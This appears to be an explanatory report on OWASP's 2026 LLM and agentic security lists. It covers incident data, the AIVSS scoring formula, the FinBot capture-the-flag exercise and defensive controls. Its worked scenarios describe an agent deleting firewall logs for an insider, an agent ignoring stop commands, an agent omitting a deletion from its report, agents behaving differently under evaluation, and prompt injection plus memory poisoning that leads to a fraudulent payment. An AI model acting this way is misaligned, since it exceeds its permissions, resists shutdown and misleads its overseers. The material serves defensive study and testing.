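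OWASP changed little in the entry's text, so NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, treats the rise as a sign that an expected danger has now appeared in practice. Wider use of agents could also explain the rise. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents were normal by 2026. If ten times as many companies run agents, there could be ten times as many incidents even if each agent is as safe as before. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how many agents were in use as well as how many incidents occurred.

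Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. His objection concerns the drawbacks of restricting the system rather than how often the harm occurs. A company can avoid some of these drawbacks, for instance by letting an agent repair a test copy of a program without giving it access to the live database.

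Some of the people who promote the result have a commercial interest in it. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity singled out excessive agency as the risk where the vote and the record agree most clearly. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, advises readers of Wilson's column on the list to remember that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam. These interests are a reason to publish the incident scores separately from the votes, though they don't make the ranking wrong.

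Unbounded consumption rose even further, from tenth to sixth. It covers uncontrolled use of a model's computing power, including attacks that run up the owner's bill. Agents make this worse because one user request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, and a failed step may repeat many times, as Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs.

A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened the entry. Hidden context exposure fell to eighth, yet Microsoft's red team found that many of its most serious attacks depended on details an agent had disclosed about itself.

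The ranking also doesn't apply to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which experts ordered by judgement, without weighted incident counts. OWASP's language-model list covers applications where the model is one component, and its agentic list covers those where the model acts through tools and memory. A company that runs agents needs both lists, but it cannot conclude from the 2026 ranking that goal hijack causes more harm than a malicious plugin.

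### Why prompt injection stayed first

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer clear cases reach public databases, and the count understates the danger. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, similarly told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign defences are working.

This explanation may be true, but it is hard to test, because a large number of incidents would also have supported ranking prompt injection first. Companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, yet leaks are still near the top of the incident record. Wilson himself thinks attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, any successful defence must lie mostly outside the model. For example, an expenses assistant might follow a hidden instruction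 but be unable to change the employee's bank account, and the firm might then never record an incident.

Under-reporting would produce the same low count even if no defence were effective. An employee may not notice that an assistant has forwarded ten invoices. Even if the firm finds out, the attack may not fit in a vulnerability database, because it can succeed without a defect in any single product. The Jira attack in MITRE ATLAS, for example, has no linked CVE number.

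Practitioners may instead overestimate the danger of indirect prompt injection. Researchers' demonstrations are memorable, and people who have watched an email take over an assistant may rank the risk too high when polled. MITRE's grades offer some support for this view, since they list the technique as demonstrated but not yet used in a real incident. Criminals who can publish a fake OpenClaw skill may see little reason to learn a less reliable method.

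The classifiers may also have counted some injections under their consequences. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a chart from the 2026 list that arranges the ten entries in rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds the weaknesses that amplify an attack, such as excessive agency, and the centre holds the final impacts. An attack such as the fake hotel bill involves all three rings. It starts with planted text, succeeds because the assistant has too much access, and ends with leaked invoices. If a classifier files the case under the leak, it isn't counted as prompt injection, even though the attack would not have happened without the injection.

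If defences keep the count low, companies without them should suffer many more successful attacks than companies with them. If victims fail to report attacks, examining agents' logs at a random sample of companies should uncover cases missing from the public databases. If practitioners overestimate the danger, unprotected agents set up as bait should attract few serious attempts. Vulnerability databases can't show which explanation is right because they don't include blocked attacks or the number of agents that attackers could have reached.

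Two findings about agents support keeping prompt injection near the top. Microsoft's red team found that indirect prompt injection was its most reliable way into deployed systems. Help Net Security headlined its report on OWASP's latest review of agent security with the claim that prompt injection still drives most agent failures in production. Neither finding measures the number of attacks, but given both, the low public count is a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

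### Misinformation

The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which is false or misleading output that appears credible enough for a person or program to act on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top by recorded incidents, and it finished seventh.

Invicti, which sells tools for testing web applications, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks an assistant to check a program for anything that looks broken. The assistant reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist and labels it critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change the live program could do more harm by "repairing" the imaginary fault. Neither case requires an attacker, so a security team that thinks mainly about adversaries may underestimate the problem.

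The choice of databases may explain part of the gap. A vulnerability database contains software flaws, whereas a database of AI harm can include a false answer that misled somebody even if no software was defective. Adding more records from AI harm databases would move misinformation up the ranking even if the actual risks had not changed. Readers would need a separate ranking for each database to judge how much this choice affects the result.

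### An open dataset of incidents

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, published under the account name emmanuelgjr, is a free dataset that can be downloaded and searched. According to its announcement, it contains 7,725 "real-world and research incidents". That is close to OWASP's 7,714, but the similar totals do not show that the two collections are the same.

The entries come from public disclosures. Each has a date, a title and a severity rating, and the table has a column for CVE numbers. The dataset also links entries to OWASP's 2025 list for language models, the ten agentic risks (ASI01 to ASI10), NIST's risk management framework and MITRE ATLAS, with MAESTRO's layers as a further reference. Each entry's quality is labelled "curated", "reviewed" or "auto".

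The dataset's website charts the entries under each of the ten agentic codes. The safest way to use the chart is to click on a bar and read the records behind it, because the dataset also covers deepfakes and jailbreaks, which don't require an agent. As in the Agent Incident Registry, an entry can have several codes, so a tall bar for goal hijack could include many cases that also appear under tool misuse.

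To answer a question about agents, an analyst could start with the curated entries, remove those in which no agent took an action, and read the rest. That might leave far fewer than 7,725 records, but they would be more informative than the total.

The codes for language-model risks are also easy to misread, because the dataset uses the 2025 numbers. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. Someone who searched the dataset for LLM06 using the 2026 list would find cases of agents with too much access and mistake them for cases of runaway costs.

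### OWASP's round-ups and its report on agent security

OWASP also publishes collections that describe far fewer cases in more depth. Claw Times reports that the round-up for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 14 April and covered eight incidents between 1 January and 11 April. OWASP matched each incident to both its list for language models and its list for agents.

Eight cases are too few to rank ten risks. If three involved tool misuse, the share would be 37.5%, but choosing one case differently could change it by 12.5 percentage points. The cases are also not a random sample, since editors choose important or instructive ones. A round-up is more useful for learning how an attack worked and whether a company's own agent has the same weakness.

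OWASP's June 2026 report on the state of agentic security is broader and gives evidence for most of the agentic categories that at first had no named incident. One flaw linked to a category is enough to show that the category is real, but ranking the categories requires comparable figures for all ten. Coker reports that OWASP also released a maturity framework for the security of agentic systems in the same month.

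### What gets disclosed

All these collections depend on someone making an incident public. Software vendors often disclose flaws so that customers install updates, but a company has less reason to announce that it configured an agent badly. Public databases therefore probably underrepresent configuration mistakes relative to product flaws. Those mistakes include much of what OWASP calls excessive agency.

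New European rules may correct part of this. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. The maker of a mailbox tool would have to report an exploited flaw in it, for example, but a company that gave a tool with no such flaw access to every employee's mailbox would have nothing to report under this rule. The notifications also go to authorities, so they may not reach public databases.

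### Duplicates and automatic tagging

One event can produce several records, such as a CVE entry, a vendor's warning and a researcher's article. A program that merges these records by matching product names could count one flaw two or three times if the product has changed its name, as OpenClaw did twice.

The opposite problem occurs when one record covers many victims. A database might have one entry for the altered LiteLLM package, which was downloaded thousands of times, and one for a chatbot's single wrong answer. Analysts who count records treat the two as equal unless they also measure harm.

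Automatic classification can sort thousands of records, but its errors distort small categories most. Suppose that 100 of 6,600 records concern attacks on messages between agents. A classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly adds 130 (2%) of the other 6,500 records. The category then contains 220 records, 59% of which don't belong there. These attacks look more than twice as common as they are, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

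MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. According to MIT, the model's classifications agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Experts disagree about borderline cases, however, and MIT expects some mistakes to remain. MIT also warns of sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. A better classifier would not correct this bias, because it can sort only the reports that people submit.

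The most useful check on OWASP's ranking would be to have people classify a random sample of records from each category by hand. If the hand count for misinformation were much lower than the automatic count, misinformation's position near the top of the incident record would be doubtful.

### Demonstrations counted beside real harm

Much of OWASP's incident data comes from vulnerability databases, which can list a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, although the project leaders describe the data as a record of what has gone wrong. Under the OECD's definitions, EchoLeak would be a hazard, but a count based on CVE records could include it as an incident alongside a theft.

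This mixture favours risks that security researchers like to study. If twenty researchers test coding assistants and nobody tests payroll agents, the database will contain many flaws in coding assistants, even if payroll agents lose more money.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* distinguishes "realized harm", where an agent's actions had real consequences for somebody, from "demonstrated capability", where a researcher showed that an agent's actions could have such consequences. Each record must include a supporting source and a sentence quoted from it, and Enkrypt AI sets aside anything it can't verify.

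The registry also records what the agent could reach, whether a safeguard existed and whether it worked. With enough of these records, analysts could compare injections that safeguards stopped with those that got through. That comparison would test OWASP's "defense effect" more directly than the total number of incidents does, although companies would have to report blocked attacks as well as successful ones.

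## Turning catalogue entries into scores, tests and controls

Rankings and incident counts describe agents in general, so a defender still has to work out what an entry means for a particular agent. Tool misuse, in which an agent does harm with tools it is permitted to use, is a good example because nearly every agent has tools.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives the example of a company that uses an agent to install security patches and grants it write access to the whole file system of every device. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion, and the company loses its record of what passed through the firewall.

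### Deciding whether the entry applies

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists three routes to tool misuse: unsafe chains of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. A defender can check each route by listing the agent's tools, what each one can change, and whose text can influence the tool calls. The update agent can delete any file and takes requests from ordinary employees, so the tool misuse entry clearly applies. The entry would matter much less for an agent that can only look up a shop's opening hours.

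Listing the tools is often the hard part. OWASP warns in its scoring document for agents that a company has blind spots if it lacks a central inventory of tools, permissions and usage policies. A defender who doesn't know that the update agent's file tool can reach the log directory would miss the problem whichever catalogue they used.

### Scoring the risk

OWASP published that document for its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and the security company Spektion still described it as the current version in the middle of the year. It covers ten "core risks", which overlap with OWASP's Top 10 for agents but are not the same:

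1. Tool misuse
2. Access control violation
3. Cascading failures
4. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation
5. Identity impersonation
6. Memory and context manipulation
7. Insecure interaction with critical systems
8. Supply chain and dependency risk
9. Untraceability
10. Goal and instruction manipulation

The AIVSS calculation starts from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score reflects how an attacker can reach a flaw, what access the attack requires and how much damage it does. AIVSS then adds points for features of the agent that could make the damage worse. An assessor gives each of ten features 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. An agent scores 0 for autonomy, for example, if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks, and 1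 if it acts alone on live systems.

The last column of the table applies this scale to the update agent, with some assumptions about details that the agencies' example leaves open.

| Factor | What it measures | Update agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent can act without a person's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | How many tools it has and how powerful they are | 1.0 |
| Language | Whether requests in ordinary language directly drive its actions | 1.0 |
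| Context | How far signals from its surroundings affect its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | How much its behaviour varies for the same input | 0.5 |
| Opacity | How hard it is to trace why it did something | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Whether it keeps memory between sessions | 0.0 |
| Identity | Whether it can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Whether it works with other agents | 0.0 |
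| Self-modification | Whether it can change its own instructions, tools or code | 0.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **4.5** |

The formula has two steps:

*uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor*

- The **CVSS base** is the flaw's score under version 4.0 of CVSS. OWASP does not accept scores from version 3.1.
- The **uplift** is the part of the remaining distance to 10 that the agent's features add.
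- The **threat multiplier** is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working attack and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because an attack written in plain language takes little work to reuse.
- The **mitigation factor** is 1.00 for weak or no countermeasures, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00.

Suppose the update agent's flaw has a CVSS base score of 7.0. With the default multipliers, the uplift is (10 − 7.0) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.31. The score is 7.0 + 1.31 = 8.31, which rounds to 8.3. OWASP uses the same bands as CVSS, so a score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and one of 9.0 or more as critical.

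OWASP's own example of tool misuse is more severe. An outsider plants instructions in an internet-facing agent, which then uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS base is 9.4, the factors add up to 9.0, and the final score is 9.9. The agent's features raise the score only slightly because the base is already close to the maximum. They matter most for flaws that CVSS alone would rate as minor, as in OWASP's example of goal manipulation, where a base of 2.1 becomes 7.1. For such cases OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since fixing the technical flaw alone would leave most of the risk in place.

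### How far the score rests on judgement

Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the update agent's opacity or how much its behaviour varies. These disagreements have little effect on the result, since half a point on one factor changes the score by about 0.15. The judgement about countermeasures has a much larger effect:

| Assessment of the update agent | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
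| As above, with no credit for countermeasures | 8.3 | High |
| Context, non-determinism and opacity each half a point higher | 8.7 | High |
| Partial countermeasures | 6.9 | Medium |
| Partial countermeasures, and one factor half a point higher | 7.0 | High |
| Strong countermeasures | 5.6 | Medium |

OWASP tells assessors to assume there is no effective countermeasure unless they can demonstrate one. But its definition of partial countermeasures includes measures that nobody has validated against realistic misuse. A company could install an untested filter, call it partial mitigation and lower the update agent's rating from high to medium. Strong countermeasures reduce a score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong countermeasures can rank as high. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as a provisional value agreed among the designers, and says it will adjust the value once companies report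 how well their countermeasures work.

The formula can also count the same fact more than once. In OWASP's tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS base score, because the damage spreads to them, and also raises the factors for tools and for work with other agents. In its impersonation example, several factors describe the attacker's deepfake agent rather than a system the defender could change.

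The order of the ten risks is uncertain too. OWASP says it lists them by expert-assessed severity, with tool misuse first and goal manipulation last. But in its December 2025 survey of contributors, access control violations ranked first, goal manipulation in the top three, and tool misuse in the upper middle. The average ratings were also close together, spanning at most 31% of the scale.

OWASP acknowledges that the scores only rank risks. It advises against averaging them, and treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. It is also developing decision trees that companies could use with the scores to decide what to fix. For the update agent, the column of factors is the most useful result, because it shows that the risk comes from broad tools and unsupervised action, both of which the team can change.

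### Practising the attack on FinBot

Many security teams have never attacked an agent, so OWASP built one, FinBot, for them to practise on. It is a "capture the flag" application, in which players earn a marker, or flag, for each successful attack. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after OWASP's deliberately insecure online shop for practising web attacks. An early version focused on goal manipulation.

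The current version of FinBot simulates a company's supplier management system. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes agents that use working tools to register suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. The challenges include tool misuse, prompt injection, data theft and unauthorised code execution, and OWASP links them to its own Top 10 lists and to MITRE ATLAS. Players can submit malicious supplier data that reaches the administrators' agents or other customers of the platform. They can also act as the administrator, connect MCP servers with altered tool descriptions, and observe how the agents respond.

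A three-hour workshop in April 2026 used FinBot to teach most of the steps in handling tool misuse. In Oakley and Modalavalasa's *OWASP FinBot Lab* (2026), participants traced the agents' decisions and tool calls to find chains they could abuse, then manipulated the agents into making an unauthorised transfer. They looked for signs of the attack in the event logs and set policies to block unsafe tool calls. Sessionize's *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action* is the listing for a shorter FinBot demonstration, meant to show which log signals reveal an attack even when the agent's output looks reasonable.

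Checking the logs matters because the update agent might truthfully report that it has installed every patch without mentioning the firewall logs. A tester who read only that report would pass the agent. FinBot can teach people where to look, but a good result there establishes nothing about the company's own agent, which has different tools and permissions.

### A catalogue as a coverage list

A red team testing the company's own agent can use a catalogue to check that it hasn't left out a whole kind of attack. OWASP points to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange that provides test requirements, attack methods and report templates for twelve categories of threat to agents.

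A category is too broad to be a single test. OWASP's scoring document divides tool misuse into problems with how an agent selects tools, how it uses them and how people oversee it. For the update agent, these problems could lead to the following tests:

| Problem in OWASP's entry | Possible test |
|---|---|
| A malicious tool imitates a legitimate one | Register a false patch installer with a similar name and see whether the agent chooses it |
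| The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Ask for a patch and the deletion of a log in one request |
| The agent misinterprets a tool's output | Return an error message that can be read as permission to delete files |
| The agent calls a tool in an endless loop | Make a patch fail every time and count the attempts |
| Nobody can stop the agent | Try to shut it down in the middle of a task without its cooperation |

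The last test is based on a scenario in which a trading agent misinterprets a prompt, makes high-risk trades and ignores commands to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand. OWASP therefore recommends an emergency stop that works independently of the agent.

Even these tests cover only part of the entry. If the update agent has four tools, it can use one and then another in twelve ways. If text can also reach the model from three places (employees' requests, patch notes and error messages), the team has 36 combinations to consider. A report that marks tool misuse as "tested" should list which combinations the team tried.

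Uchibeke's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* describes a public contest in which players tried to persuade banking agents to make unauthorised transfers. The contest had five levels of defence and $6,500 in prizes. In six days, 1,149 players made 4,524 attempts. The organisers used OWASP's Top 10 for agents as a coverage list and recorded seven of the ten risks as exploited or observed.

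Uchibeke concludes that the other three are still theoretical at agents' current level of autonomy. The contest is weak evidence for that, because players who win money by talking an agent into a transfer have little reason to try attacks that don't lead to one. A gap in a coverage list may mean that an attack doesn't work, that nobody tried it, or that the agent lacked the feature it targets. A red team can record these three cases separately to avoid confusing them.

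### Choosing controls

OWASP's main guide to building defences, the GenAI Security Project's *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0*, appeared in July 2025. It accompanies OWASP's list of threats and gives technical recommendations to the people who build and defend agents. For tool misuse, the guide recommends logging every tool call with its parameters, monitoring how the agent carries out its plan, and sending the results to the company's central security monitoring, according to Entro's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*. These measures would record the deletion of the firewall logs, provided the agent couldn't also delete that record.

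The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers the whole life of single agents and groups of agents, including architecture, identity and access controls, runtime protection, supply chain security and assurance testing. Several of these areas are relevant to tool misuse. Access controls determine which files the update agent can change, runtime protection can stop a harmful call while the agent is working, and assurance testing checks whether these limits work.

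OWASP also introduced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026, announcing it together with the new Top 10 for language-model applications (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). A control standard generally sets out what a safeguard should do, rather than what can go wrong, so that different companies can build and check safeguards in the same way. The standard is three months old, so there is little experience of using it yet.

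The agencies that gave the update agent example also give the most direct advice on it. They recommend running agents in an environment without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Removing write access stops the deletion however the insider words the request. Human approval is useful if the company sometimes has to delete old logs.

Several of their other recommendations apply to tool misuse in general:

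- The company should allow only approved tools, in versions it has checked.
- The system should verify permission at every call. An agent that checks only at start-up may keep acting on a permission that no longer applies.
- The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval. The agent should not make that decision.
- Tool descriptions should follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

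Verifying permission would also stop the insider if the system checked the employee's rights as well as the agent's. None of these measures removes the whole risk, because the agent needs to change system files to install patches and could still install a bad one. The agencies recommend keeping a way to restore an earlier, working state, which would limit the damage.

*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) translates each of OWASP's ten risks into controls, ideas for detection and governance checkpoints, and compares them with the agencies' advice. For the update agent, the control would block changes to logs, and the detection would be an alert whenever the agent tries to change them. At the governance checkpoint, a named manager would have to approve any new tool before the agent receives it.

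### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies' guidance is the clearest sign of official interest in the catalogues. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026. CISA wrote it with America's National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance.

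The agencies recommend threat modelling with up-to-date lists of risks and name OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS as examples. Their further reading includes OWASP's Top 10 for agents and its Top 10 for language models, but not Microsoft's taxonomy or the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO. They sort risks into five groups of their own: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

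They also warn that existing lists may miss attacks unique to agents, because OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS focus on weaknesses in the models. This was already partly out of date, since ATLAS had been adding techniques against agents since 2025, and OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which the guidance lists as a resource, had been out for almost five months. But it is still true that lists can miss attacks on agents, because nobody can list attacks that haven't been discovered yet.

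Official citations are only partly independent confirmation that the lists are sound. OWASP consulted the British agency on its Top 10 for agents, and the agencies' further reading includes a guide by Sotiropoulos, co-leader of OWASP's agent initiative, to implementing the British government's code of practice for AI security. The agencies' guidance also has no legal force of its own, so it does not require any company to use a catalogue.

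The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data or systems, and to give them more freedom in stages. Changing system files on every device a company owns is not low-risk, so if the company followed this advice strictly, it would not give the job to an agent yet. The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, and conventional software can install patches without a language model. A team that goes straight from a catalogue entry to a list of controls can easily overlook that option.

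### Checking that a control works

After adding a control, the team should repeat the attack that succeeded before. The number of repetitions needed depends on the control. If the operating system blocks any change to the log directory, the block doesn't depend on the model's output, so a few tests of the permission and of other routes to the same files can establish whether it works.

A filter meant to recognise harmful requests needs many more tests because the model's behaviour and the attacker's wording both vary. If ten independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the upper limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to the kind of attack the team tried.

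The agencies write that reliable validation of agents is nearly impossible because current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. The agencies suggest testing with different tools, levels of autonomy and surroundings, and collecting several responses to the same prompt. The difficulty of testing agents is another reason to prefer controls outside the model, because a team can check those controls directly.

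A successful test also becomes outdated. OWASP recommends a new assessment at regular reviews, when new attack methods appear, and whenever a company adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection. For example, if the update agent later received a tool for compressing old files, that tool might be able to overwrite the logs even though the file tool could not.

For this reason, a threat model should not become a compliance checklist. *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, a practitioner's post on DEV Community, presents OWASP's list as a map of how agents fail and where to place controls, "Not as a checklist. Not as a compliance item." The company with the update agent could truthfully tick boxes for an approved list of tools, a log of every call and human oversight. The insider's request would still succeed if the approved file tool could reach the firewall logs and nobody reviewed the calls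 until the following week.

Checklists can help make sure that a team considers every category before a launch, but checking entries one at a time can hide problems that arise between parts of a system. The agencies therefore recommend adding System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that examines how components and people interact. In this example, the failure comes from combining the agent's broad permissions with requests from people who don't have those permissions, even though the file tool works correctly and the agent follows its instructions.

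### Do the lists reduce incidents?

Neither OWASP's scoring document nor the Five Eyes guidance gives evidence that organisations using the lists suffer fewer or smaller incidents. OWASP writes that organisations that have used AIVSS successfully over several rounds of assessment typically build up records of recurring weaknesses, which help them find similar problems faster, but it names no such organisation and gives no figures. The FinBot exercises and the banking contest produced successful attacks on agents, but did not compare companies that use a catalogue with companies that don't.

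Such a comparison would be difficult. Companies that adopt the lists probably take security more seriously in other ways, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also appear to have more incidents, because they log every tool call and notice attacks that others miss. A fair study would have to compare companies with similar agents and monitoring, and count incidents in proportion to how much the agents do. A smaller study could give two groups of engineers the same agent, let only one group use a catalogue, and have an independent red team attack both versions.

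The case for using the catalogues therefore rests on the individual controls. Blocking write access to the firewall logs prevents the update agent from deleting them, and a company can verify that on its own system. No one yet knows whether engineers with a catalogue are more likely to think of that control than those without one.

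## Where the catalogues agree, conflict and leave gaps

A single catalogue entry covered the update agent's deletion of the firewall logs. Many attacks need several entries, and a company that uses more than one catalogue also has to match entries across them.

Suppose a firm's expense agent pays suppliers as well as employees. In May it receives a €90 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to remember that this supplier is pre-approved, and the agent stores that as a note. In June a second invoice arrives from the same supplier, for €6,000 and with no hidden instruction. The agent retrieves the note and pays the invoice.

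### One payment in four catalogues

The table lists this event's codes in OWASP's two agent lists, Microsoft's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS. The event is invented, so the codes come from comparing it with the entries' definitions.

| Step | OWASP's threats | OWASP's Top 10 | Microsoft | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows hidden text in the invoice | T6 goal manipulation | ASI01 goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Obfuscation; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
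| The agent stores the false approval | T1 memory poisoning | ASI06 memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning (memory) |
| The agent retrieves the note and pays | T2 tool misuse | ASI02 tool misuse | Excessive agency (nearest match) | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The firm loses €6,000 | No entry | No entry | No entry | External Harms: Financial Harm |

The catalogues agree most closely on the stored note. Each has one entry for it, under a similar name. But the match depends on where the attacker puts the false rule. If the rule were in a supplier handbook that the agent searches, ASI06 would still apply, but Microsoft has a separate entry for poisoned knowledge bases, and OWASP's list of seventeen mostly omits them.

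The four catalogues agree least on how to classify the payment. OWASP calls it tool misuse. Microsoft's nearest entry is excessive agency, because the agent could spend €6,000 without anyone's approval. ATLAS classifies it as the attacker acting through the agent's tools, and is the only one of the four with a code for the financial loss.

Analysts could also disagree about the first row. One might drop T6 and ASI01 because the agent's goal in June was still to pay approved suppliers and only its information was false. Another might keep them because the hidden text made the agent do something in May that nobody at the firm had asked for. If an employee had approved the payment because the agent described the supplier as pre-approved, the event would also fall under T15, ASI09 and Microsoft's entry on bypassing human approval.

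Having several codes for one attack helps a defender because each marks a place to intervene. The firm could strip hidden text from invoices, keep approvals out of the agent's memory, or pay only suppliers in a register that the agent cannot edit. But the overlap can mislead anyone counting incidents, because the firm's one lost payment adds a case to three entries in each OWASP list.

*MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol, criticises this overlap. Its example is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after users have come to trust it. The threat falls under several of OWASP's agentic categories but matches none precisely, which makes the categories less useful to an engineer securing a particular connection. Stressing this problem helps justify *MCP-38*'s own more specialised list, but the example is sound, because a rug pull involves a compromised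 component and could lead to tool misuse or a hijacked goal.

### One class for each attack

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) avoids double counting by assigning each attack to exactly one class. The review screened 186 sources published up to July 2026, kept 98 and extracted 284 attacks from them. Two attacks count separately if they work in different ways, but not if they differ only in wording, target model or the damage they do.

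| Class | Attacks | Sources that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors that a trigger activates | 19 | 14 |
| Attacks between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

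Each attack is classified by its decisive cause. An attack belongs under memory poisoning only if it would fail without the poisoned memory, and the memory is not just a channel for delivering instructions. The invoice attack would count once, as memory poisoning, because the June payment depended on the stored note. If the hidden text had made the agent pay immediately in May, the attack would count as prompt injection.

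Two people coded the sources independently. Before settling their differences, they chose the same class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75, which is good for categories with such close boundaries.

The two coders agreed much less about what counted as one attack. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct records appeared in both sets. Even if both coders apply the class definitions perfectly, they will get different totals if one counts the invoice and the later payment as two attacks and the other counts them as one. The total of 284 therefore depends on how the team resolved these cases.

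Using a single class prevents double counting, since the eight classes add up to 284, but it doesn't remove the overlap. A firm that knew only that the invoice attack was memory poisoning might clean the agent's memory and leave its power to make payments unchanged. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore record other features in separate fields that can hold several labels, including where the attacker inserts the malicious content, what activates it and which of the agent's abilities it abuses. An incident database could do the same, using one class for totals and several labels for choosing defences.

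The review also shows why a crosswalk cannot match entries by name. Manipulation of goals is the review's smallest class, but goal hijack is first in OWASP's Top 10. These rankings are compatible because Truong-Le and colleagues class ordinary hijacking by planted text as prompt injection. Prompt injection ranks first by the number of sources that cover it but second by the number of distinct attacks.

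### Which threats the frameworks cover

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty wrote *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* in March 2026 in response to a request for information from NIST. The paper compares sixteen security and governance frameworks with a much longer list of threats.

One catalogue began with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. A generative AI model was then prompted to look for threats to each component and connection, and to explain why each threat differed from those already known for a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

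Some items describe specific scenarios. For example, a company might let a request go ahead automatically if nobody responds within two hours. An attacker could then submit a dangerous request on Friday evening, and the agent would carry it out before anyone reviewed it on Monday.

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 for every item. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific countermeasure. Nguyen and colleagues count an item as covered if it scores at least 2. The table shows the four leading frameworks and two others for comparison.

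| Framework | Items covered | Items with direct, specific guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a set of threats and controls for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | 40.9% | 0% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

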